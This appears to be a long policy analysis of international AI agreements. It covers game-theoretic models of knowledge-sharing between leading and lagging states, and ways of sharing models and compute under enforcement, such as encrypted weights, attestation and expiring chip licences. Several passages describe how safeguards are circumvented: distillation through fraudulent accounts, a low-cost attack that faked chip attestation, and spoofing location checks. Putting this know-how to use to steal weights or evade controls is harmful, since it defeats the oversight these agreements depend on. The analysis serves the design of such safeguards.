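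In the worked case, a laggard with no hope of winning might still do research for its everyday benefits. One period of research lowers its payoff by 1.25, including the failures it causes, and raises it by 3.8α on average. If α is below about 0.33, research isn't worthwhile, and a distant laggard drops out even though the leader shares nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would carry on, but the leader is willing to share its discoveries however far behind the laggard is, because it wants to avoid the laggard's failures. Above 0.5, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself once the gap is wide enough, and the laggard goes on racing.

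In the worked case α is 0.9, so a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Stafford and Trager find that this Goldilocks effect appears when discoveries are frequent, each discovery is unlikely to be the decisive one, α is in a middle range, and the stakes of the race, τ + κ, are high. If α is too high, no gap allows a deal.

Surprisingly, the deal works only when the stakes are high. If losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard in the worked case accepts the deal at every gap, but the leader refuses it at every gap. The leader also has less to lose from a race, so it no longer has enough reason to share.

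The upper limit on the gap also depends on the terms, which the model fixes at one unit per discovery. If the laggard in the worked case also paid the leader a fee of 0.2 per period, the leader would keep sharing at any gap, and a laggard three or more units behind would still prefer the deal to a race. The lower limit is harder to move, because at a gap of 1 the laggard would want at least 0.36 per period on top of the knowledge, and the leader would break the deal rather than pay more than 0.29.

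### Why knowledge can work where money fails

If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stay out of the race, the laggard can take the money and start racing the next day.

Regular payments avoid this problem, but the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard is paid to do nothing, so the gap grows. Suppose the laggard would give up a race once it was four units behind. When the gap reaches 4, the leader no longer has to fear a race and stops paying. At a gap of 3, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery, which takes two and a half periods on average at ν = 0.4, will end the payments. It may prefer to race while it still has a chance. A leader that foresees this stops paying at a gap of 2, and by the same reasoning the deal can unravel back to the start.

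Shared knowledge prevents this by keeping the gap constant. The laggard remains as able to race in the twentieth period as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to go on sharing. The laggard's ability to defect is therefore part of what keeps the leader to its side of the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes a different approach to stability and looks for the agreement that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. In the worked case, that increase is 24 percentage points for a laggard at a gap of 2. An agreement that cut it to zero would remove the laggard's temptation to leave, but it would also remove the leader's main reason to keep sharing.

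In some cases that Stafford and Trager examine, deals using either money or knowledge work, and in others only money does. Knowledge works and money fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries are rare, the leader may keep paying for so long that the laggard has no reason to leave. A widening gap between the two can even help, because it makes a race less likely if something unexpected upsets the deal.

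Research on nuclear bargaining supports the same logic. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) argues that a rival will stop making concessions once a state can no longer build nuclear weapons, and that a state which expects this may build them while it can. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds that continuing concessions can hold, because the state will start building weapons if they stop. In both cases, concessions last as long as the recipient is still able to build weapons.

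A state can still build a basic nuclear weapon after its rivals design better ones, but a laggard that stands still in an AI race loses its chance of winning. Cash is therefore a weak inducement to stop while the leader keeps advancing, though it could work under an agreement that also stopped the leader, since the gap would no longer grow. Remote access to a model probably resembles cash in this respect. Stafford and Trager mention it only as another way for the leader to compensate the laggard, but a laggard that uses a model without learning how it works would fall further behind each time the leader improved it.

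### Secret research and hidden discoveries

So far each state has been able to see what the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one side at a time.

In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. It can't make full use of its own discoveries without revealing the research, and a failure would also reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share from the start. For others, the laggard stays honest even though the leader can't check, for instance because transformative AI is likely to take a long time or because failures are common or harmful.

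In the second extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one unit every K periods. With ν = 0.4, sharing a unit every two periods would slowly close the gap, and sharing one every three periods would slowly widen it. A long run without discoveries can close the gap completely, leaving the leader with nothing to share. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses. The deal can still be worth making if discoveries are moderately frequent, moderately valuable and individually unlikely to be decisive.

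Stafford and Trager also argue that cheating matters less in practice than it seems. A leader can hardly profit from discoveries it has to hide, and large-scale cheating by the laggard would involve hiring and purchases that others would notice. The second point weakens as better training methods reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

Delayed detection is also a problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can develop AI quickly or only as fast as safety research advances. If a firm's new models stay hidden for a time before it deploys them, a cheater can build up a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk of disaster is high, the firms can sustain restraint however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and at low risk they can't sustain it even if the delay is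 very short.

Better information about a rival may also reveal that a deal is impossible. A leader that learns it is far ahead may see no need to share, and a laggard that learns it is close behind may decide to race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds in a related model that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster.

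### Where the model departs from a real agreement

In the model, each state has a single stock of knowledge, and every unit the leader shares brings the laggard closer to transformative AI. This differs from the comparison with the IAEA, which suggests that the leader shares harmless knowledge and keeps dangerous knowledge to itself. Sharing is safe for the leader only because it has also moved ahead by one unit, and because the next frontier discovery always has the same chance, θ, of being decisive. The laggard's chance of winning a race therefore never rises, however much it has learned.

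This suits an agreement that protects a lead. If the aim is to keep a capability out of everyone's hands, each unit of knowledge shared brings another state closer to it. The model can't represent that danger, because it ends when the first state reaches transformative AI. It also lets the leader develop transformative AI at full speed.

A real agreement might try to share only knowledge that has little to do with the forbidden activity. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on research by Vaynman and Volpe, who find that arms control is most likely to succeed when the controlled technology is easy to distinguish from civilian uses and not closely integrated with them. Most knowledge about training AI models doesn't meet these conditions, since the same methods can improve both a translation tool and a dangerous system. Knowledge about using finished models is easier to separate, but it gives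 the laggard less ability to resume the race, and the leader keeps sharing because the laggard has that ability.

The gap stays constant only if the laggard learns nothing except what the leader gives it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a laggard that starts six months behind and advances through both its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader. Such progress during a sharing deal would shrink the gap, and in the worked case a fall from 2 to 1 is enough to make the laggard defect. The leader could compensate by sharing less, but it would need to know how much knowledge was leaking.

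The threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe. Suppose the laggard in the worked case, at a gap of 2, does one period of research, discovers nothing and is caught. A race would then be worth 24.9 to the leader and −4.7 to the laggard, while resuming the deal would be worth 37.2 to the leader and −2.4 to the laggard. Both would prefer to resume the deal, and a laggard that expects to be forgiven can risk a breach. Governments could commit to a shorter punishment that they would actually carry out, but it would deter less.

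Stafford and Trager leave races with more than two states to later work. If a leader dealt with ten laggards, each would be a different distance behind, so terms that satisfied one might drive another to defect and might not be worth offering to a third. A second leader would cause more trouble, because a laggard could turn to it if the first stopped sharing.

### How much shared danger restrains a race

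Later models differ on whether a danger to everyone makes rivals more careful, and the answer affects how much a sharing deal can achieve.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can hold back from racing without sharing any knowledge. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. In one numerical example, racing is the only stable outcome if the yearly risk rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer stable. A leader that is close enough to the safe level may slow down until its rival catches up, giving up its lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares knowledge but stays ahead.

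*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It models two rivals deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI first. If the AI fails, the loser suffers as much as the winner. The possible damage is therefore the same whether a rival goes first or second, so increasing it doesn't slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, restraint can be stable if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of going first.

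Tan's remedy is to share the prize itself. If I is the cost of deployment, D the damage to each rival and π the chance that the AI is safe, the loser's share must be at least (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D). With a 10% chance that the AI is unsafe, the minimum share is a third if the damage is ten times the cost of deployment, and 48% if it is a hundred times the cost. But the winner would have to hand over this share after winning, when the loser could no longer threaten to race. Tan assumes that a treaty enforces the transfer. Stafford and Trager do not assume this, and the leader in their model shares nothing after the breakthrough.

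These results differ mainly because the models assume different sources of danger. In Stafford and Trager's model, each state's research causes additional failures, so persuading the laggard to stop makes the world safer. In Tan's basic model, the AI is equally risky whoever deploys it first, so neither rival reduces the danger by letting the other win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI, and the leader can reduce it by slowing down. If most of the risk comes from the most capable systems, trading knowledge for a laggard's restraint removes little of it, and an agreement would also have to restrain the leader.

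### What a small state can bargain with

A country that can't do serious AI research has nothing to threaten the leader with, because it can't win the race and causes no failures by taking part. In the worked case, each unit the leader gave such a country would lower the leader's payoff by 8.55 and raise the country's by the same amount, so no terms would leave both better off.

That result depends on the assumption that the two states divide a fixed benefit. This may be roughly true of two countries that sell AI services to the same customers. But a health ministry that uses an AI model to read X-rays takes very little from the provider, which might share the model in return for a small favour. Small states therefore have the best chance of a lasting deal when they ask for things that don't compete with the provider's own business, or when they have something else it wants, such as minerals,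 sites for data centres or diplomatic support. The formal model leaves out these assets, but each gives the provider a reason to keep sharing.

A somewhat stronger state could use the possibility of developing dangerous AI as leverage. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) describes how West Germany, South Korea and other American allies tried to win military help and other concessions by hinting that they might build nuclear weapons. Volpe finds that a state's bargaining position is strongest in a "Goldilocks zone", when it first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb. As its programme grows beyond that point, its threat becomes more believable but its promise to stop becomes less so. If AI bargaining works the same way, a country that receives its own chips and learns to train models may gain bargaining power even if it never breaks a rule.

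Several small states could also pool their research and bargain as one larger laggard. The leader would then have an incentive to offer the most important member a separate deal, so the group would need rules against accepting one.

The political scientists Bas and Coe find a different pattern in nuclear bargaining. Their theory predicts deals when a weapons programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, but not in between, and they find support in the historical record. Late deals have to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. Stafford and Trager's laggard can't hold out for better terms because the terms never change. In a real negotiation the terms would change, and a provider that offered the most to the states closest to dangerous AI would give the others a reason to keep developing it.

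## Sharing AI models through remote access, protected weights or weaker versions

A provider can share an AI model by running it on its own machines and giving the recipient remote access, by placing the weights with an approved host in the recipient's country, or by handing over a copy of the weights. Each successive option makes the recipient less dependent on the provider and leaves the provider with less to withdraw if the recipient breaks the agreement.

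### Remote access

With remote access, the provider decides who gets an account, how much each account can use, which version of the model is available and which requests to refuse. For example, Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 anyone could use Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for free through its API, up to a limit of 50 requests a day and 32,000 tokens a minute. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

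The provider can also read the requests, as they arrive or in a later audit, to look for work that the agreement forbids. Such monitoring often fails. In testimony to the United States Senate, Toner (2026) said that the leading American AI companies use several layers of checks against misuse, with mixed success, and must balance these checks against ease of use. Checks under an agreement between governments could be stricter than those on a consumer product, because the provider can require each ministry to register its users. But monitoring reduces the recipient's privacy, and a foreign ministry won't want to draft its negotiating position on a system that another government can read.

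The provider can close a departing state's accounts within minutes, but keeping the state out afterwards is harder. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which they were not allowed to use. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which quotes these figures, it is almost impossible to shut out such users completely. A state that had lost its accounts could try the same thing and might collect useful material that way, but it could hardly run its hospitals on fake accounts, because the provider might close them at any time.

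### What remains after the accounts close

People who have learned to work with one model can mostly work with another, and so can much of their software. For instance, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) describes connecting Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic built for its own models. Kimi K3 was usable, although the testers still preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus for difficult decisions. A departing state would probably have a similar experience, keeping most of what it had built but losing some quality.

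The state could also train its own model on the answers it had saved, a technique developers call distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can distill them too. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

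Sources disagree on how much capability passes from one model to another in this way. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes the transfer as involving "minimal performance loss". But a White House memorandum from April 2026 found that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals, though they resemble them and sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The memorandum also warned that the copiers can leave out the original's safeguards.

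Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) provides the most useful estimate. It compares DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, with smaller models trained on its outputs. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
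|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached about nine tenths of the teacher's AIME score, and the smallest a little over a third. Not all of this came from the teacher, because the students were existing models that already had some ability. R1 also shows users its reasoning, whereas many closed models hide theirs. Interconnects suspects that Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

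From a wider range of evidence, Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and its examples use different measures, such as data saved or model size.

People who train models on another model's outputs tend to describe it as a useful start that leaves most of the work to do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by someone who uses the technique at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes and failures. Interconnects makes the same point, and adds that another model's outputs sometimes make the model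 trained on them worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* supports this with experiments on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model on example answers. Its results suggest that a model can lose ability even when the model it learns from is just as capable.

Test scores may also make the copies look better than they are. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a student model can get good benchmark results through imitation without learning how to recover from mistakes, and therefore do badly on long tasks. The paper doesn't measure this, but if it is right, a departing state's copy would be weakest at the long, independent work that governments increasingly want AI to do.

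Even a several-fold saving matters to an agreement that limits training. If the saving were fivefold, the country in the example, with its 1,000 H100 chips, could achieve in under five days what would otherwise take 23. A limit that counts only the operations in the country's own training run leaves out the computing used to produce the teacher's answers. Inspectors would need to find out where the training data came from as well as how long the chips ran.

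A departing state can use answers it saved from a shared model to train a copy. This adds less to the value of leaving if anyone can buy access to the model, because the best open-weight model is only months behind and the state can download that instead. If the provider sells the model to nobody else, the saved answers may be the only source of that capability outside the provider's control. Access to unreleased models therefore needs the closest monitoring and the tightest limits on use.

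### Licensed hosts in the recipient's country

Some governments will refuse to run their tax offices or hospitals on computers abroad. Belfield discusses this problem for a proposed joint project in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train frontier models together. One option is for users in every member country to connect to the project's own computers. Another is for the project to transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs and offer API access to users there.

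The second option shortens the distance requests travel, and the service can continue if an undersea cable breaks. A host can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps from the country's own courts or schools. The provider can stop sending new versions and withdraw the licence, but it can't switch off the model the host already has.

Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that makes low-enriched uranium and ships it to nuclear power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts the fuel. An international AI agency would likewise check that the hosts don't copy the weights or fine-tune them to have dangerous capabilities.

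Model weights are harder to guard than nuclear fuel. Inspectors can weigh fuel and notice that some is missing, but a host can copy weights without removing the original. Low-enriched uranium needs a lot more enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas the weights are already a finished model. A reactor also needs new fuel as it uses up the old, while a model can keep running on the same weights.

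Copying a model is also quick. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and could be sent abroad in under 40 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A host can slow down a thief by restricting its outgoing connection, since written answers need very little bandwidth. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take more than eight months. This restriction helps against hackers, but not against a government that seizes the drives.

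### Encrypted weights on approved hardware

Encryption can make the drives useless to whoever takes them. Ordinary encryption protects a file only while nobody is using it, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing closes this gap by shielding data from the machine's owner even while the chips are working on it. A provider could use it as follows:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the host. Nobody can use the file without the decryption key.
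2. The host loads approved software onto approved chips. The hardware sets up a protected area that the host's staff and the rest of its software can't read.
3. The hardware sends the provider a signed record of which chips it contains and what software is running on them. This step is called attestation. The signature depends on a secret key that the manufacturer put into the hardware.
4. The provider checks the record against its list of approved hardware and software, and checks that the host's licence is still valid. It then releases the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
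5. The chips decrypt the weights inside the protected area and answer users' requests from there.
6. The key expires after an agreed period, and the host has to ask for another.

If the state leaves the agreement, the provider stops releasing keys. The model stops running when the current key expires, and the host is left with a file it can't read. As long as the protection holds, the state keeps no more than it would have after remote access, namely its skills, its software and the saved answers.

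The parties can negotiate how long the key lasts. If it lasts a day, the provider can end the service almost as fast as it can close an account, but a day-long connection failure also stops the model. A key that lasts a month protects the recipient from such failures and gives it time to arrange a replacement if the provider cuts it off. But it also gives a departing government a month with the decrypted weights still inside a machine on its territory.

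The recipient gains some privacy, since the approved software can encrypt users' requests so that the provider never sees them. But then the provider can no longer check what the model is doing. The two sides could agree on software that refuses certain requests or keeps records for an international inspector. Any fine-tuning would have to happen inside the protected area, so the recipient could adapt the model only in ways the software allowed. The recipient would also have to trust the model without being able to examine its internal workings, although its own experts could test it.

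Much of the technology is already on the market. Nvidia built confidential computing into the H100, and Microsoft has rented out H100s with this feature since 2024. Apple uses a similar system on its own chips to handle AI requests from iPhones. These services mainly protect customers' data from the company that runs the machines. Google's service is closer to what an agreement would need. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on machines in customers' own data centres, using Nvidia's confidential computing to protect both the model and the requests. Government agencies in Singapore were among the early customers.

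The protection slows models only slightly. In 2024, researchers from Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, and other institutions measured the slowdown on H100s. It was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest models they tested, because most of the delay came from moving data in and out of the chip. The largest had 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A model of Kimi K3's size has to run on many chips, and encrypting the traffic between them may slow it more.

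Security is the bigger problem. Confidential computing was developed to defend against intruders and dishonest cloud companies, and manufacturers generally don't promise that it will withstand someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked servers with Intel and AMD processors in this way. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys and showed that an attacker could fake the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. A provider that relied on a faked attestation might release the decryption key to a machine with no protection.

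Manufacturers can fix a flaw like this in their next products, and the provider can remove the affected machines from its list, but neither step helps once someone has copied the weights. Suppose a provider has hosts in 50 countries, and each host has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one host loses them within three years is 78%. This assumes the risks are independent, but one design flaw could expose all 50 hosts at once.

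If an agreement is meant to protect a lead, the encryption has to hold only until the model is no longer ahead of others, which may take less than a year at the current pace. An agreement that bans a capability needs protection that lasts as long as the ban. That is hard to achieve when the recipient keeps the hardware and researchers keep finding new ways to attack it.

### When the host's own government is the thief

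RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A developer below SL3 probably can't stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing the weights, and Belfield reports that no AI company met SL3 in September 2024. A developer needs SL4 or SL5 to keep out a determined state.

Working at these levels is unpleasant. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in small windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and need permission to attend conferences abroad. The authorities may look into applicants' finances and private lives. They may also turn down those with close relatives in a hostile country, because its government could threaten the relatives.

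In a licensed host country, the hostile government may be the host's own. Every local employee would then fail the test about relatives. Belfield expects companies to need help from their own country's security services to reach the highest security levels, but here those services might try to take the weights themselves. They could order the staff to cooperate, cut the building off from the outside world and spend years examining the machines.

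A host that had to withstand this would need more protection than SL5 requires of a company in a friendly country. Nobody inside the country could ever hold the decryption keys. The machines would have to erase their keys as soon as someone tampered with them, and do so reliably even if the attacker had spare machines to practise on. The provider or an international body would probably also want its own guards on site to raise the alarm and shut the machines down. A recipient that had asked for a local host to depend less on foreigners might find it hard to accept foreign guards at its data centre.

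Hardware can partly help. Belfield would require every state-of-the-art AI chip to include protected areas and attestation, which in 2024 were common on ordinary chips but less so on the most advanced ones. But no commercial product is guaranteed to protect weights from a government that owns the building where the chips are kept. For now, a provider should place weights in another country only if it would accept that country's government having them.

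### Older, narrower, filtered and slower models

Sharing a model is easier to accept if the model is weaker. The provider could share a model that does only one kind of task, or a general model one to three generations old. It could also share its best model but filter the answers, or limit its speed and the number of copies that run at once. The recipient will compare each of these options with the models it can download for free.

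Old general models do badly in this comparison. In 2024 Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years. At that pace, a model one generation behind is already one to two years old, and closed models lead open ones by less than that. More frequent releases don't necessarily help. Claude Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until June 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in mid-July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above it for text on the evaluation site Arena and cost 40% less, and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. A government that received Opus 4.8 that summer as a reward for signing an agreement could soon have downloaded a comparable model for free.

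An older model can still have some value in areas where open models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a lag of about seven months on a test that involves assembling furniture from photographs, compared with four months on average. An older model would also be worth more if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, because last year's secret model could then be better than anything on sale. Many recipients would also welcome an older model that came with the computing power to run it, though the computing power would be the main benefit.

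A narrow model can be more valuable than a much more capable general one if the provider trained it on data that nobody else has. A hospital with too few radiologists would benefit from a good model for reading X-rays, but that model would be of little use for building a forbidden AI system. Narrow models are also easier to test than general ones because they do fewer things. Dennis and colleagues see a case for deliberately spreading applications in health, education and agriculture even where security concerns restrict general models. The provider could often give the recipient the weights of such a model, so the recipient would not have to worry about losing access.

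Narrow models aren't always safe. Some help scientists design biological molecules, and Belfield expects government institutes to test these for dangers too. For many ordinary tasks, such as translation, a free general model is probably good enough already. A narrow model is a real benefit mainly when it depends on unusual data or has passed tests that a health ministry would otherwise have to pay for.

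Filters leave the recipient with most of the current model's advantages. A teacher or an engineer would rarely notice that the model refuses to help with weapons. People who defend computer networks or study diseases would notice more often, because their legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones. Filters also can't withhold help that the recipient can get elsewhere. If an open model will answer the questions that the filter blocks, a user can use the better model for the harmless parts of a project and the open one for the rest. The filter then withholds only the extra help the better model could have given with those questions, which may still be important in fields where the newest models are far ahead.

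A speed limit instead reduces how much work the recipient can do with a model, without reducing the quality of that work. A country could use a slow version of the best model to check the design of a dam or plan its response to an epidemic, and use free models for routine paperwork. But it couldn't set thousands of copies to work on AI research. For a small number of hard problems, a slow version may be the most helpful of the weaker versions.

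A limit high enough for everyday use would not prevent distillation, though. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. If 100,000 civil servants each received 1,000 tokens a day, the country would collect that many in 40 days. Most of these answers would make poor training material, but the provider couldn't tell that from the number of tokens alone.

The filters and the speed limit work only while the provider or the protected hardware controls how the model runs. Someone with an ordinary copy of the weights can run the model at any speed and remove its safeguards. The limits of an older or narrower model are part of the model itself, so they are the only restrictions here that remain once the recipient has the weights. The recipient can still try to improve the model with further training.

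### Copied weights

Once the recipient has a usable copy of the weights, the provider can ask for the original drive back, and an inspector can confirm that a particular machine holds no copy. But no inspection can rule out another copy elsewhere. The weights also work without contacting the provider, so the provider can't switch them off remotely.

The recipient can also pass the weights on. A departing government might publish them or sell them to a country that never joined the agreement. A provider should therefore consider everyone the recipient might give the model to. Judging the handover by the recipient's own abilities is risky, because a country that can barely run the model could still sell it to one that can run it well.

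A state that has a copy of a model still needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s to hold it in memory, which would cost about $1.1 million at the prices Scher and colleagues cite. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the number to 18 but might make the model slightly worse. Both numbers exceed the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored, so inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a state that ran such a model at full speed. Smaller models would fit below the limit. The country in the example could run up to 28 copies of the larger model on its 1,000 chips, which might be enough for some ministries but not for a whole population.

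Engineers also have to keep the machines running, connect the model to other software and repair what breaks. Poorer countries often lose people with these skills. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022, and top researchers at the leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year. A state that has relied on the provider's engineers may have to find its own within weeks of leaving the agreement.

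Without updates, the model gradually becomes less useful. It lacks information about events after its training, and new kinds of attack may get past its safeguards. The state can train it further, but it can't tell from the weights how the developer made them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability can differ by a factor of up to 61 because of developers' proprietary techniques. The study leaves out reasoning models, so the factor may be different for the newest systems. Still, a state that left with the weights but not the methods could need many times the provider's compute to make the same improvements.

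## Sharing compute as rented capacity or as chips on the recipient's soil

A provider can share compute by giving the recipient time on machines the provider keeps, or by delivering the machines. The chips can also sit in a third country, or in the recipient's country under foreign management. Engineers have proposed building some of the provider's control into the chips, so that a state that owned them could still lose the use of them if it left the agreement.

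### Four ways to share compute

What a state keeps after leaving the agreement depends on who controls the building, who supplies the spare parts, and who holds the passwords and cryptographic keys needed to run the machines. The table covers chips without special locks.

| Arrangement | Who controls the building | Who holds the keys | Who supplies spares | What happens on the day of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
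| Cloud credits | Provider | Provider | Provider | The account closes; the state keeps what it has copied out |
| Jointly owned cluster in a third country | Host country | Joint operator | Manufacturer, through the operator | The operator ends access; the state may still own a share |
| Foreign-run data centre in the recipient's territory | Provider's company, within reach of the recipient's police | Provider | Provider | Staff can wipe the machines and leave; the government can seize the chips |
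| Chips the recipient owns | Recipient | Recipient | Manufacturer | The chips keep running; deliveries and updates stop |

Cloud credits are vouchers for time on the provider's computers. A state that plans to leave can first finish a training run and download the result, so the provider has to check the state's work while the state is still a member.

A cluster in a third country gives neither the provider nor the recipient physical control of the chips. Several states might pay for it together and divide the computing time. The host country could seize the cluster, though, so the members would want a host that they all trust and that has little use for the chips itself. The provider also gives up some control, because it may need the other owners' agreement before cutting off anyone's access.

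While relations are good, a foreign-run data centre in the recipient's territory works much like rented compute. The company's staff run the machines, and local users have accounts. When the recipient leaves the agreement, the staff can erase the stored models and keys. But someone with physical access to an ordinary server can usually install new software and restart it. The recipient would need engineers who know such machines, and the company may well have trained some. Foreign management might therefore delay the recipient's own use of the machines by only a few weeks.

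If the recipient owns the chips, the provider can still withhold spare parts, but this works slowly. Suppose a tenth of the working chips fail each year and the recipient can't replace any. A cluster of 10,000 chips would still have 9,000 working after one year and about 7,300 after three. A provider that wants the chips to stop sooner needs a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a feature built into or around a chip that reports, limits or stops the chip's use.

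### Location checks

The simplest mechanism tells the provider roughly where a chip is. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a check that relies on the time messages take to travel. It could work as follows:

1. The provider sets up trusted computers, called landmarks, at known places.
2. A landmark sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted.
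3. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back.
4. The landmark measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres.

The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. The result usually identifies only the country, although a landmark close to the data centre can give a more exact position. In a stricter version, the chip restricts itself whenever it can't confirm that it is in an allowed place. Whoever runs the landmarks could then switch off a chip by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could send these messages anonymously, or accept landmarks run by several states.

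Companies and lawmakers disagree on how ready location checks are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the proposal, that the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is still more plausible than the association's, because the check needs only a chip that can prove its identity and a few well-placed servers. It should therefore add little to the price of a chip.

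A state with physical possession of a chip might extract its secret key. Another machine could then impersonate the chip, and the state could move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue. They also describe a low-tech substitute that is available immediately, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building.

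Location checks were designed to detect chip smuggling. A state that leaves an agreement can pass every check while training a forbidden model, as long as it keeps the chips where the provider installed them.

### Licences that expire

A provider that wants to stop a chip remotely can't rely on sending it a "stop" signal, because the owner controls the cables and can block the signal. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip has to need regular permission to continue. An expiring licence resembles the expiring key for encrypted weights, but it controls the whole chip instead of one model:

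1. The manufacturer gives the chip firmware, its lowest-level software, that looks for a valid licence. The chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and refuses to go back to an older version.
2. A licensing authority signs a licence for that particular chip and a fixed period, such as 90 days.
3. The chip checks the signature and compares the expiry date with its internal clock.
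4. Before the licence runs out, the owner asks for a new one. The authority may first want evidence from inspectors or from the chip's own records that the owner has followed the rules.
5. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops or falls back to a short list of harmless tasks.

A licence can also cover only certain activities. For example, a chip might need a licence for a large training run but not for running models that answer users' questions. In a dispute, the recipient would then risk losing its training programme, but its hospitals would keep their AI services.

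Existing chips contain many of the necessary parts. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think new firmware could add licences to these chips, which would be much quicker than designing new hardware. The chip's designers would have to help, because a chip rejects firmware that its designers haven't signed. Licensing would therefore need little new equipment, and its main drawback for the recipient would be the risk that the provider misuses it or that a technical fault stops the chips.

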